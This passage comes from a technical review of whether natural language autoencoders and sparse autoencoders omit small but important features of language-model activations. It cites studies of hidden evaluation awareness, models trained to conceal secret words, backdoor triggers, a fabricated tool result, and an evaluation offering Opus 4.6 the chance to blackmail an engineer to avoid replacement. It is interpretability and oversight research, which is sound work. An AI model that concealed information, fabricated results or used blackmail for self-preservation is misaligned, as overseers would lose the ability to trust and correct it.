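The same researchers looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They sampled 50 tokens from each response, and a grader checked whether any of the 50 explanations referred to an evaluation. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts had at least one such explanation, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

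In one evaluation, unlike in the others, the model wrote down its suspicion more often than the explanations mentioned it. This evaluation places the model in a simulated company where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Sampling accounts for part of the difference, because the written suspicion takes up a small part of a response thousands of tokens long. But the explanations for tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention it either.

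This is one of the few cases where the response certainly contained a suspicion that the nearby explanations did not mention. The activations at those tokens may have held little trace of the suspicion at the layer the NLA reads. A classifier trained directly on the activations could help settle whether they did.

### Scores that fall while the reward rises

Bazzani and Mossing tested their NLAs for Qwen3-8B repeatedly during training, on tasks closer to an auditor's work. For three of the tests, they chose attributes of a writer that would help predict the next word but that a chat assistant rarely states: a blogger's age group, the era of a piece of prose, and an essay writer's native language. They removed documents that gave the answer away. A judge model read explanations of the activations at four to eight tokens of each document and looked for signs of the attribute.

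As a check, they asked Qwen3-8B itself to guess the attributes, using 32 wordings of the question. With almost every wording, it guessed more accurately from the explanations than from the document. The explanations therefore contained information about the writer that the model did not report when given the document.

Two other tests concern the model's reasoning. In the hint test, Qwen reads 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. The explanation has to show whether the mark caused Qwen's wrong answer, which the researchers determined by also running the question without the mark. In the MATH test, Qwen has to answer competition problems without written working, and the explanation at the last token before the answer should mention a plausible technique. A further test uses 20 versions of Qwen that other researchers had trained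 to keep a word secret. The judge reads one explanation and has three guesses at the word.

Every score improved greatly in the first 100 of the 500 training iterations. After that the scores diverged, although the reconstruction reward kept rising. These results are averages over twelve runs, with three random seeds for each of four versions of the recipe.

| Test | What the explanation has to reveal | After iteration 100 |
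|---|---|---|
| Secret word | A word that the target model conceals | Rises for most of training |
| Injected concept | A concept that the researchers added to the activations | Rises for most of training |
| MATH | The technique behind an immediate answer | Falls |
| Historical period | The era of a piece of prose | Falls |
| Author's age | The age group of a blogger | Stays about the same |
| Hint influence | Whether a misleading mark caused a wrong answer | Stays about the same |

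Bazzani and Mossing offer three possible reasons, and only one is that the reward gives too little weight to some information. For the author's age and the hint, the activations may not contain much more information than the explanations convey. Changes to the recipe didn't improve these scores either. The hint test requires predicting what the model would have done under different circumstances, and other researchers have found that several activation-based methods, including NLAs, predict this no better than the transcript alone. Claude Opus 4.8 was also much worse at inferring a blogger's age from the text than at inferring era or native language, so the clues to age may be weak.

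For the secret word and the injected concept, they suggest that the verbalizer had not fully learned to mention information that the reward favours.

They attribute the results for MATH and historical period to neglect. The argument is stronger here because the target model does not change during NLA training. If the explanations revealed the era at iteration 100, that information, or the clues from which the verbalizer inferred it, was still available at iteration 500. Training had not failed either, since the reward was still rising. Other content, perhaps quotations from the passage, had apparently replaced this information in the explanations.

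However, a score can fall without any omission. When an explanation makes conflicting claims about the era, the judge lists them separately and the explanation gets only partial credit, so adding a wrong era lowers the score even if the right one is still there. Lek and colleagues found that claims unsupported by the source text and writing defects both increased with FVE on all three of their models. More garbled or contradictory explanations could explain some of the decline in both tests. It would help to count how often the correct era or technique still appears anywhere in the later explanations.

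It is also an assumption that this information is faint, since nobody has measured what share of the activation the era or the technique accounts for. The squared-error argument would explain the decline, but the decline could be explained equally well if this information were moderately large and the verbalizer had learned to use its 150 tokens in ways that earned more reward.

There is some independent evidence that a single claim has little influence on the score. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tested a released NLA by editing one claim in an explanation to make it false. The original explanation scored better than the edited one in only 60.2% of 35 comparisons, against 50% for guessing. With a standard error of 6.7 points, that is barely distinguishable from chance. The edited claims were all about the input text, so the result is not direct evidence about claims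 that describe the model's own reasoning.

### Information that leaves the average unchanged

The reward can also miss information for a reason unrelated to size. Lek and colleagues point out that a text can become more informative without increasing the reward, because an ideal reconstructor's guess depends only on the average of the activations that share a text. In their example, four equally likely activations point left, right, up and down. An explanation that amounts to "horizontal" rules out two of the four, but left and right average to zero, so the reconstructor's error stays at 2.

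Something similar could happen with a feature that can point either way. Suppose a model has a strong view of whether a user is honest, and represents trust and distrust as opposite directions. An explanation that mentions the strong view without specifying whether it is trust or distrust would be useful to an auditor but would not improve the reconstruction.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the text and a noisy copy of the activation, and the reconstructor must remove the noise. The reward adds up the errors over many noise levels. In the example, a noisy copy might point roughly halfway between right and up, and the word "horizontal" would let the reconstructor tell that the original pointed right.

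Such a reward should also discount small features less, although Lek and colleagues do not make this argument. If a feature has a Gaussian strength with variance $\sigma^2$, and the text conveys that strength exactly, the text's gain over the range of noise levels they use is close to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\left(1+2981\,\sigma^2\right)$$

where 2981 is $e^8$, the ratio of signal to noise at the cleanest level. A feature with a variance of 1 would earn about 4.0, and one with a variance of 0.01 about 1.7. Under squared error, the larger feature would earn 100 times as much as the smaller one, and here it earns only 2.3 times as much. Text cannot convey a strength exactly, so real gains would be lower, but each one would depend on how much the text narrows down the strength relative to its usual spread and less on the size of the feature.

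Flow-NLA's explanations contained fewer unsupported claims and writing defects than those of ordinary NLAs, and were about equally informative. Classification accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of the three models, while predictions of whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification improved on one model and worsened on the other two. So the blind spot seems to matter little for broad questions. Lek and colleagues did not test whether Flow-NLA mentions faint features more often.

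### Changing how much of the vector a concept fills

The most direct way to study faintness is to vary the strength of a known concept. Bazzani and Mossing built vectors for 58 concepts by contrasting passages about each concept with other passages. They added a vector to Qwen's activations at layer 12, at every token, and let the rest of the model run. The NLA then described the result. With $m$ for the median length of an activation at that layer and $v$ for a vector of length one, the change is

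$$h\rightarrow h+\alpha\,m\,v$$

If $v$ is at right angles to an activation of typical length, the concept's share of the changed activation's squared length is $\alpha^2/(1+\alpha^2)$. Most of their scores use $\alpha=1$, which gives the concept a share of one half, though they also tested other strengths. A 1% share would need an $\alpha$ of about 0.1, so success at $\alpha=1$ shows that NLAs report a very strong concept but is weak evidence about faint ones. The concept also passes through twelve more layers between the injection and the layer that the baseline NLA reads, and these can amplify or shrink it.

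Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered more weakly, adding vectors for awareness of being tested to the activations of Opus 4.6, each a tenth as long as a typical activation in the middle of the model. On all six evaluations, steering towards awareness made the explanations mention it more often, and steering away made them mention it less often, even where the model's written output showed no suspicion of being tested. Because they added a vector at every layer, the total change at the layer that the NLA reads was probably a good deal larger than a tenth. Still, the result suggests that explanations can reflect a concept that does not dominate the activation.

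Both experiments change importance together with size, because a stronger injection makes the concept a larger part of the activation and also has more effect on what the model writes. Bazzani and Mossing also selected for effect. They chose layer 12 because injections there steered the model most effectively and coherently, and they left out the concept of xylophones because its vector did not make Qwen talk about xylophones. That vector was as long as the others but had too little effect, while the case that matters for omission is a small feature with a large effect.

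### Averaging over tokens

Running an NLA on every token of a long transcript takes too much compute. Bazzani and Mossing tried to cover more text by scaling the activations of several neighbouring tokens to equal norm, averaging them and explaining the average. This changes a feature's share of the vector without changing anything in the target model.

Suppose that each activation consists of a feature with magnitude $a$ and other content with magnitude $b$, and that the other content is unrelated from one token to the next. Averaging over $w$ tokens shrinks the unrelated content to $b/\sqrt{w}$, because its parts partly cancel. A feature that is present at every token keeps its magnitude $a$, while one that is present at a single token shrinks to $a/w$. The shares of the two kinds of feature are then

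$$\frac{a^2}{a^2+b^2/w}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{a^2}{a^2+w\,b^2}$$

With $a^2=0.09$ and $b^2=0.81$, the feature has a 10% share of a single activation. Averaging over 16 tokens raises its share to 64% if it is present in all of them and lowers it to 0.7% if it is present in only one. Real activations have much in common across tokens, so the true changes will be smaller, but they should go in the same directions.

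The experiments support this. Explanations mentioned the secret word far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else, and averaging over more tokens steadily reduced how often the judge could recover it. In a test of fabrication, Qwen had to look up a fact with a broken tool and invented the result without admitting it. Explanations were about equally likely to reveal the invention at every token in the invented passage, for example by mentioning "mock license records". Averaging over more tokens made detection more likely until the window became longer than the invented passage, and less likely after that.

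The secret word is lost partly because the averages are unfamiliar input to the NLA, and not only because of dilution. When Bazzani and Mossing also trained an NLA on averages of 4 to 256 tokens, it was better at recovering both the word and injected concepts at wide windows than an NLA trained only on single tokens.

How much an explanation omits depends on the token position it describes. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied released verbalizers, without retraining, to twelve models that each conceal the word moon, ship or snow. The explanations contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions. If positions were independent, reading the explanations at ten random positions would give a 78% to 96% chance of seeing the word at least once. Positions are not independent, and in a real audit nobody would know which word to look for.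 Still, reading several explanations can make it easy to find a fact that most of them omit.

### Reading several layers

For Qwen3-8B, as in the audit of the hidden objective, what the explanations mention depends on the layer. Bazzani and Mossing trained their baseline NLA on layer 24. For six of the secret words, it revealed the word more reliably from an early layer's activation, although it was not trained on that layer. It also reported concepts injected at layer 12 more reliably from layers 12 and 18 than from layer 24. Some of what the baseline explanations omit is therefore easier to find at other layers.

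Their multilayer NLA receives the activations of layers 8 to 35 at one token, but its reconstructor rebuilds only the layer 24 activation. It was more sensitive than the baseline to concepts injected at early layers and to the six secret words, and it did about as well or better on the other tests. The researchers note that the gain on injected concepts is unsurprising, because the injection happens at one of the layers the NLA now receives.

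The reward had not changed, so the improvement suggests that the baseline's omissions were partly due to its input. The information may have been easier for the verbalizer to read at early layers. The verbalizer could then report it, either because it still helped to reconstruct layer 24 or because including it barely lowered the reward.

Bazzani and Mossing tried rewarding the reconstruction of several layers (8, 12, 16, 20 and 24), but neither of their two reconstructor designs showed a clear benefit. In another version, an added component summarized the activations of all earlier tokens and passed the summary to the verbalizer. This improved the historical-period score and made little difference elsewhere. Information about the era presumably accumulates over many tokens, and no single activation needs to hold all of it.

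The short final training phase, which rewarded factual accuracy, lowered the NLA's sensitivity to injected concepts, perhaps because these concepts have no basis in the text.

### Subtracting one activation from another

When researchers want to know how further training changed a model, they can run the original and the retrained model on the same text and subtract one activation from the other:

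$$\Delta=h_{\text{retrained}}-h_{\text{original}}$$

Subtracting the original model's activation from the retrained model's cancels everything the two models represent identically. If retraining adds a feature of magnitude 0.1 to an activation of length one, the feature accounts for about 1% of the retrained activation's squared length, so the reward for mentioning it would be tiny. The difference contains only the new feature, and NLAs scale every input to a fixed length, so the verbalizer receives that feature at full length.

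Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested this with the released NLAs for four open models. They first used word analogies to check that verbalizers can interpret sums and differences of activations. For example, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" should give something close to "queen". At the token of the word itself, 80% to 87% of the explanations named the expected word, and they almost never mentioned the subtracted word.

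They also measured how far retraining moved the activations. For Qwen2.5-7B models that conceal a secret word, the median shift was 0.088 of the usual variance between activations on neutral prompts and 0.30 on prompts that asked about the secret. On neutral prompts, an explanation that described the original model's activation perfectly but ignored everything retraining changed would therefore have an FVE of about 0.91, well above what any of these NLAs achieve.

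The main experiment used neutral prompts that never mention a secret. Explanations of the differences named the secret word for most of the retrained models. They usually did so most often at tokens before the user's message, where the word could appear without any cue from the prompt. Explanations at positions inside the user's message named it less often, mostly in under 30% of cases. The assistant's turn was the least informative part of the prompt, whereas Bazzani and Mossing found the secret word most often at the start of that turn. They read ordinary activations from a different model, and their test prompts concerned the secret, so the findings need not conflict.

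The explanations mentioned "book", and to a lesser extent "song", for all the retrained models, so a control was necessary. An explanation that mentions either word is weak evidence that the model conceals it. The experiments also don't show how much the subtraction itself contributes, since they did not include the same search for secret words in the retrained model's activations alone.

Subtracting one model's activations from the other's removes what they share, but the changes still compete for space in the explanation. If retraining adds one feature of magnitude 0.3 and another of magnitude 0.1, the smaller one makes up 10% of the difference's squared magnitude. Blasi Núñez and colleagues may have seen this effect, since the positions where explanations often named the secret word tended to differ from those where they mentioned secrecy or hints. They suggest that when one concept dominates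 the difference, the short text leaves little room for the other.

Habits from training also take up space in the explanations. In a second task, the researchers compared Qwen with versions that others had trained on harmful advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. Such training can make a model misbehave more broadly. An agent had to work out what the retraining had been about, and received a grade from 1 to 5, with 5 the best. It averaged 2.67 with NLAs, 3.18 with activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations) and 3.55 with a method built specifically for activation differences. An agent that could only talk to the two models scored 1.80. The NLA explanations usually opened with the genre and format of a text, such as "Blog-style article tone", and mentioned the subject only sometimes and in passing. The agent mistook the recurring format for the main finding.

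Blasi Núñez and colleagues continued training the verbalizers on differences, with a bonus for naming the target word. The bonus equaled the reward for raising the cosine similarity between the original and rebuilt vectors by 0.5. For Qwen2.5-7B, mentions of the correct word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% on models whose secret words did not appear in training, while mentions of other models' secret words mostly stayed below 2%. The differences had therefore contained the information that the original verbalizer omitted. That verbalizer had not been trained on differences, so the omission could reflect unfamiliar input as well as neglect. For Gemma-3-12B the gain was much smaller, from 5.9% to 10.0%.

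The bonus also displaced other content in Qwen's explanations, where words related to concealment became less frequent by 9 percentage points on average and by 56 points at one position. In Gemma's explanations, those words became more frequent. Rewarding explanations for mentioning one important fact can evidently make them omit another, at least in short texts.

The researchers trained the verbalizer on positions where it already named the secret word some of the time, because they worried that it could not learn to mention what it never samples. It also improved at many other positions, but it did not learn to name the word at positions where it never did so at the start.

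### The missing experiment

None of these studies varied a feature's magnitude in the activation while holding its behavioural importance fixed. Injecting a feature changes both. Averaging or subtracting activations comes closer, because the target model runs exactly as before and a secret word matters just as much to its behaviour. But these methods produce vectors that the model never uses and that most NLAs were not trained on. They also test what a trained verbalizer can read, whereas the main question is what the reward trains it to write.

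Such an experiment should be possible. Researchers could choose a feature with a known direction, multiply its component of the activation by a constant at the layer the NLA reads, and divide it by the same constant before the next layer uses it. The model's output would stay the same on every input, but multiplying a feature with a 1% share by ten would raise its share to about 50%. Researchers could then train one NLA for each version and count how often its explanations mention the feature.

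The verbalizer might find a larger feature easier to read, regardless of the reward. Researchers could separate the two effects by leaving the activation unchanged and multiplying only the reconstruction error along the feature's direction. If the explanations then mentioned the feature more often, the reward would have caused the earlier omission. If they did not, the more likely causes would be the warm start, the limited number of samples in training, or a verbalizer that cannot put the feature into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise this last possibility for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. A model may be unable to describe its own trigger even when other methods can detect it.

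## Scoring by the effect on the model's output

Researchers can replace an activation with its reconstruction, as Gurnee did, and measure how much the model's predictions change, rather than comparing the two activations directly. The penalty for omitting a feature then depends on how later layers would have used it, however small its share of the activation.

### Loss recovered and its baseline

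The usual measure is the model's loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the token that actually comes next. Substituting an imperfect reconstruction generally raises it. Many papers convert the rise into a score called loss recovered, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, define as

$$\frac{H^*-H_0}{H_{\text{orig}}-H_0}$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the loss of the unmodified model, $H^*$ is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ is the loss when the activation is set to zero. A score of 1 means that substituting the reconstruction left the loss unchanged, and 0 means that it raised the loss as much as setting the activation to zero.

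Replacing a whole activation with zeros damages the model's output so much that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Suppose that the original loss is 3.1, the loss after substituting the reconstruction is 3.4, and the loss with zeros is 11, about what a uniform guess over 50,000 tokens would give. Loss recovered is then 96%, even though the geometric mean probability of the correct token has fallen by about a quarter. If replacing the activation with its mean instead of zeros gives a loss of 5, the same reconstruction recovers only 84%. These figures are invented, but the choice of baseline can change the score by this much for the same explainer.

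*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a research log from 2026, avoids the baseline by dividing the rise in loss by the original loss. It tests SAEs with 8 active directions, trained on the middle layers of two Pythia models. The larger model, Pythia-410M, had a higher FVE than Pythia-70M (0.961 against 0.807), yet substitution raised its loss more (76% against 66%). If Pythia-410M had an original loss of 3 and a loss of 11 with zeros substituted, that 76% rise would count as 71% of the loss recovered.

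The FVE was misleading because the larger model's activations had 18 times the variance, so an error nearly four times as large was still small relative to it. The cosine similarity between original and rebuilt activations was lower for the larger model (0.81 against 0.86), which agrees with the loss.

The comparison between the two models is shaky because the uncertainty intervals overlap and each SAE was trained on only 10 million tokens. With 32 active directions and ten times as much training, the larger model did slightly better on loss. A more reliable result involves only the smaller model. Training its SAE with 8 active directions on 50 million tokens instead of 10 million raised the FVE only from 0.81 to 0.86, but halved the rise in loss from 66% to 33%.

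### KL divergence after substitution

Loss can fall even though the predictions have changed. Suppose that the model gives two tokens a probability of 50% each, and that substitution changes this to 80% and 20%. If the first token comes next, the loss falls by 0.47. The KL divergence compares the two sets of predictions directly:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\sum_t p(t)\,\ln\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

where $p$ is the original prediction and $q$ is the prediction after substitution. In the example it is 0.22, whichever token comes next. If the text really followed the model's own predictions, the average rise in loss would equal the KL divergence. On real text the two differ, and errors that happen to improve the predictions can cancel others in the average loss.

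Both measures test whether the reconstruction is enough for the model to go on. They don't test whether the part left out matters. Makelov and colleagues added a test for this in their work on GPT-2 Small's completion of sentences with two names. They replaced an activation $a$ with

$$\mathbb{E}[a]+(a-\hat{a})$$

which is the mean activation plus only what the explainer failed to rebuild. They then compared the drop in performance with the drop from using the mean alone. If the model does nearly as badly in both cases, the remainder held little that the task needs. If it does much better with the remainder, the explainer has left out something useful. The test requires a task with a clear measure of success. Theirs was the difference between the log-probabilities of the two names, which is more sensitive than counting correct answers.

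### Training on the output

A score that measures the effect on the output can also serve as a training objective. Braun and colleagues introduced this for SAEs under the name end-to-end training. They froze GPT-2 Small, substituted the SAE's reconstruction for the activation at one layer, and compared three objectives, each with the same kind of L1 penalty on the strengths:

- Local training minimizes the squared error of the activation itself, as in an ordinary SAE.
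- Output-only training minimizes the KL divergence between the original predictions and those after substitution. The squared error of the activation plays no part.
- Output training with later layers minimizes the KL divergence plus the squared error of the activations at all layers after the substitution. It still ignores the error at the layer where the SAE sits.

For a fair comparison, they picked three SAEs from the middle of the network that raised the loss by similar amounts from its original value of 3.14.

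| Objective | Active features per token | Features in use overall | Rise in loss | Length of reconstruction relative to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 | 0.92 |
| Output only | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 | 0.31 |
| Output with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 | 0.56 |

(The lengths exclude the first token of each text, where activations are unusually long.)

The local SAE needed more than twice as many features as the output-only SAE to preserve the model's performance equally well. The ratio was also above two in an early layer and a late layer. With the same number of active features, both kinds of end-to-end SAE caused less than 45% of the increase in loss that local SAEs did. Giving the local SAE a larger dictionary or twice as much data did not noticeably narrow the gap.

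So squared error made the ordinary, local SAE use much of its code on content that hardly affects the next token. Part of that content was PC1, the direction mentioned earlier that has little effect on the output. In the late layer, one cluster of similar directions contained 593 from the local SAE and 2 from the SAE trained on the output and later layers. The 593 pointed partly in the opposite direction to PC1. When Braun and colleagues replaced the PC1 component at each token after the first with the component from another text, the KL divergence was only 0.01, less than for any other of the top 30 principal components.

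The end-to-end SAE also used fewer features because it merged some distinctions. The local SAE had separate features for the word "by" in phrases such as "led by", "killed by" and "stop by", while the end-to-end SAE had features for "by" or "from" in many different contexts. If a distinction makes little difference to the next token, training on the model's output doesn't reward keeping it, though an auditor might well want to know that a passage concerns a killing.

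### The same output by another route

An SAE can match the model's predictions in many ways. In directions where the sensitivity matrix from the earlier section is close to zero, the reconstruction can be almost anything. If the reconstruction is wrong in a sensitive direction, a second error in a later layer can compensate for it.

The output-only SAE's reconstructions were less than a third as long as the original activations. This has little effect on the output because the model normalizes an activation before each component processes it. Squared errors at the later layers were much larger than for the local SAE, and correcting the lengths reduced this gap considerably but did not remove it. Two output-only SAEs with different random starting points also learned quite different features, although they matched the model's predictions about equally well.

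Braun and colleagues worried that the SAE might create a feature that works through a transformation in a later layer that the model never uses, or uses for something else. A reader would then mistake the feature for part of the model's own computation. To make this less likely, they added the later-layer errors to the objective. With this term, the errors at later layers were nearly the same as for the local SAE, and different starting points gave similar features. The SAE used about nine more active features per token than one trained on the output alone, though its loss was somewhat lower.

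The remaining error at the SAE's own layer may be harmless, since the SAE no longer has to reconstruct information that no later layer uses. But the added term is also a squared error, measured at other layers, and Braun and colleagues note that it may encourage the SAE to learn features that matter less to the output.

### A short fine-tune

End-to-end training took two to three and a half times as long as local training in these experiments, and the factor can be far larger in practice. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, gives the example of training six SAEs on a model's middle layer. Each step needs two forward passes and a backward pass, which together take about four times as much compute as one forward pass. The model has to run to its last layer instead of stopping halfway, which doubles the compute. The six SAEs can't share one set of recorded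 activations, which multiplies it by six. Collecting activations therefore takes up to 48 times as much compute as in local training.

Karvonen's alternative is to train an SAE on squared error as usual and switch to a mixed objective for the last 25 million tokens, out of budgets that typically run from 250 million to 5 billion:

$$\tfrac12\left(\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\right),\qquad \alpha=\frac{\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathrm{KL}}$$

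The factor $\alpha$ is recomputed for every batch to keep the two terms the same size. Without it, one term could far outweigh the other, because their ratio ranged from 50 to 1,000 depending on the model, the layer and the scaling of the activations.

The fine-tune cut the rise in loss from substitution by 20% to 50%. On Gemma-2-2B it matched or beat full training with the mixed objective when 40, 80 or 160 directions were active, but did worse with 20. (Karvonen calls that full training "end-to-end" too, although the objective includes the squared error at the SAE's own layer, which Braun and colleagues left out.)

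Karvonen concludes that squared-error training leaves a common error that is easy to correct. Other experiments in the paper suggest that this explains the improvement from fine-tuning more simply than the SAEs learning many small, important features they had been missing. A rank-2 adjustment to the SAE's weights, meaning a change confined to two directions, captured more than half of the improvement. Small networks placed after the SAE captured about 60%, and adding them to an SAE that had already been fine-tuned brought almost no further improvement.

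A rank-2 adjustment could hardly teach an SAE thousands of neglected features, but it could correct a small, systematic error along one or two directions to which the model is very sensitive. In that case, squared error would still have undervalued something that matters, but it would be a few directions rather than many concepts. A large drop in KL divergence after fine-tuning therefore does not necessarily mean that the explanations have become much more complete.

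### Choosing features by gradient

Gradient SAEs, from Olmo and colleagues, leave the training objective alone and change which directions the SAE may use. Where an ordinary TopK SAE ranks directions by their strengths $z_i$, a gradient SAE ranks them by

$$z_i+\beta\,z_i\,\left|d_i\cdot\nabla_x L\right|$$

where $d_i$ is the dictionary direction, $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient of the next-token loss with respect to the activation, and $\beta$ is a constant. The product of strength and slope estimates how much the loss would change if the feature disappeared. Olmo and colleagues set $\beta$ to 100,000. Typical slopes along their dictionary directions were two to three hundred-thousandths, so the second term was usually two or three times as large as the first. A direction with a strength of 1 and a slope four times the typical size could then outrank one with a strength of 3 and a slope a tenth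 of the typical size.

This is close to what is needed to capture a small but influential feature, because size alone no longer determines whether the feature enters the code. On GPT-2 Small, gradient SAEs had about the same reconstruction error as TopK SAEs and increased the model's loss slightly less. With 32 active directions, 34% of their dictionary entries were dead, compared with 43% for TopK SAEs. Three human raters found directions from the two kinds of SAE about equally interpretable.

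The largest difference was in steering. Olmo and colleagues added each direction to activations in arbitrary contexts and measured the probability of the tokens that the direction points towards. On average, gradient SAE directions raised this probability more than five times as much as TopK directions did. The strongest directions in the two dictionaries had about the same effect. The averages differed because fewer gradient SAE directions had no effect.

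These results fit the idea that ordinary SAEs neglect influential features, but they don't show that the gained features were small. Steering adds every direction at the same length, so it measures sensitivity and not the effect of the feature at its natural strength. Like the sensitivity matrix, the gradient can be close to zero on an activation plateau, as Olmo and colleagues acknowledge, or when the model is nearly certain of the next token. The ranking is then based on size.

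### Better fidelity and other measures of quality

Karvonen and colleagues ran more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on SAEBench, a set of eight tests. One test measures loss recovered. Others measure whether a single direction can identify a known concept (sparse probing), whether editing a few directions changes one fact about a city without changing the others (RAVEL), and whether removing a few directions removes an unwanted association from a classifier (spurious correlation removal, or SCR).

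Karvonen and colleagues found that gains in loss recovered did not reliably come with gains on the other tests. With fewer than 100 active directions, Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and specific features in a hierarchy, scored lower than several other designs on loss recovered. Yet they scored best on five of the eight tests in the usual range of 40 to 200 active directions. Enlarging the dictionary raised loss recovered for every design, but most designs then did worse on SCR and on a test for feature absorption.

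Absorption can make an explanation omit a feature without changing any score computed from the rebuilt activation alone, even one that runs it through the rest of the model. Suppose that a model represents "starts with S" along $b$ and "snake" along $a$, at right angles. An SAE can activate one entry instead of two on "snake" by learning an entry for that word that points along $a+b$, and using its entry for "starts with S" only on other words. The rebuilt activation is the same, so the squared error and the KL divergence don't change. But the code for "snake" no longer lists "starts with S", and a person who searches for that feature will conclude that it is absent.

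The comparison with the other tests needs caution because some of them are poor. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of these tests. SCR and a related test, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), can get worse as an SAE trains. On artificial activations with known features, SCR ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs, though sparse probing tracked the true quality reasonably well. When Chanin compared four SAEs that differed in only one setting, the tests' rankings were nearly uncorrelated (an average rank correlation of 0.08), and none separated the SAEs as clearly as squared error did. A test that is mostly noise would also fail to follow loss recovered, so part of the mismatch may be weak evidence about fidelity.

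The same caution applies to Karvonen's fine-tuned SAEs. SAEs with an L1 penalty improved on sparse probing and RAVEL but got worse on SCR, while TopK SAEs improved on SCR and TPP but got worse on RAVEL. Without SCR and TPP, the two unreliable tests, fine-tuning clearly helped the L1 SAEs and may have slightly hurt the TopK SAEs. The L1 SAEs had more to gain because shrinkage makes their reconstructions worse before fine-tuning.

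SAEs trained on the mixed objective from the start did notably worse on RAVEL and absorption than SAEs trained on squared error, despite similar loss. Karvonen suspects that the order of the data is the cause. Training on the output requires processing whole passages, so each batch contains many related activations, whereas ordinary training shuffles them. A larger batch made no important difference in the fine-tuning stage, but Karvonen did not test this for full training. Alternatively, the output-trained features may be closer to what the model computes and merely harder for people to match with familiar concepts.

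### An output reward for a natural language autoencoder

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Bazzani and Mossing, and Lek and colleagues all reward their verbalizers for helping to rebuild an activation. An output reward would replace the squared error with the KL divergence after substitution:

$$r(h,z)=-\mathrm{KL}\left(p(h)\,\big\|\,p\!\left(\|h\|\,\frac{\mathrm{AR}(z)}{\|\mathrm{AR}(z)\|}\right)\right)$$

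Here $p(\cdot)$ is the target model's prediction given an activation. The factor $\|h\|$ restores the original length, which the usual recipe discards. The claims below are inferences from this definition and the SAE results, since those three groups did not train with such a reward.

Compute would be less of an obstacle than for SAEs, because sampling text already takes so much of it. In Bazzani and Mossing's recipe for Qwen3-8B, the verbalizer generates up to 150 tokens, each of which passes through all 36 layers. Testing the rebuilt activation at layer 24 takes about 450 times less compute, because only one token passes through the last 12 layers if the states of earlier tokens are stored. Measuring the effect on the next 16 tokens as well would bring the added compute to about 4% of that used for sampling. Training the reconstructor on the KL divergence would need a backward pass through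 the same layers, which takes more compute but still little compared with sampling.

The bigger problem is that a verbalizer could earn this reward without explaining much, because the text only has to convey the next-token prediction. "The next word is almost certainly Paris" might be enough for a reconstructor to produce a vector that makes the model predict "Paris", even if that vector differs from the original in every other respect. The auditor would then learn only what the model's output already shows. This shortcut would be easier with text than with an SAE's code, because text can name a token briefly and exactly.

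Scoring the following tokens as well would make the shortcut harder. The model's later predictions draw on the activation through attention, so the explanation would have to convey whatever information they use, such as who a pronoun refers to. But those predictions can also draw on the intact activations of the other tokens in the passage. If several of those activations contain the same information, losing it from this one has little effect, and the reward for describing it is small.

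### What an output score misses

Even without such shortcuts, rare features barely affect the average output score, just as they barely affect the average squared error. A verbalizer would still receive the full penalty whenever it omits one, but an SAE has to reserve a dictionary entry for the feature, and training barely rewards it for doing so.

Measuring effects that appear much later in the output takes a lot of computation. To detect the plan in the earlier coding example, researchers would have to let the model write the next fifty lines with the rebuilt activation in place, and repeat this many times to separate the effect from the randomness of sampling. An evaluation could do this for a few hundred passages, but doing it for every text in training would cancel the saving estimated above.

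An output score gives an explanation no credit for mentioning content that the model represents but doesn't use. For example, the model might recognize that a task is artificial but write the same code either way. Reconstruction error rewards mentioning such content in proportion to the feature's share of the activation, so it is the better score in these cases.

An output score can also overvalue uninformative content. For example, training a verbalizer with an output reward would strongly favor explanations that help rebuild PC1 in Qwen-2.5-7B.

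### Mixing the two

For small errors, adding $\alpha$ times the KL divergence to the squared error gives each feature a combined importance of $1+\tfrac12\alpha g_i$, where $g_i$ is the model's sensitivity along the feature's direction. The 1 comes from the squared error, so a feature that the model never uses still has an importance of 1.

The earlier example with three features shows the trade-off. The topic has a variance of 16, the tone 4 and the test 1, and the description may use 3 bits. Suppose that the tone has no effect on the output, while an error in the test feature matters 100 times as much as an equal error in the topic. The output error is then the topic's error plus 100 times the test's. With no description, the output error is 16 + 100 = 116.

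| Objective | Bits for topic | Bits for tone | Bits for test | FVE | Output error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error only | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.86 | 101 |
| Output error only | 0.84 | 0 | 2.16 | 0.57 | 10 |
| Squared error plus 0.1 times output error | 1.47 | 0.40 | 1.13 | 0.78 | 23 |

The mixed objective removes 80% of the output error, compared with 91% for the output objective and 13% for squared error. It also keeps most of the FVE and allocates a small share of its bits to the tone. But if the output error has full weight instead of a tenth, the tone again gets no bits.

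The SAE experiments also favour combining reconstruction error with the KL divergence. When Karvonen fine-tuned with the KL divergence alone, the loss on held-out text was almost the same as with the combined objective, but the squared error was much worse. Braun and colleagues got more stable features by adding squared errors at later layers, with a modest loss of sparsity. For an NLA, a reconstruction term would also block the simplest shortcut, which is to convey only the next word, because a text that did this would rebuild the activation poorly.

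A mixture still neglects features that are both small and unused. In the example, a fourth feature with a variance of 1 and no effect on the output would get no bits under any of the three objectives. A model's unspoken recognition that it is being tested could be such a feature. Getting the verbalizer to mention it would require a reward that depends on something other than the rebuilt activation and the model's next few words.

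## Testing the explanation itself

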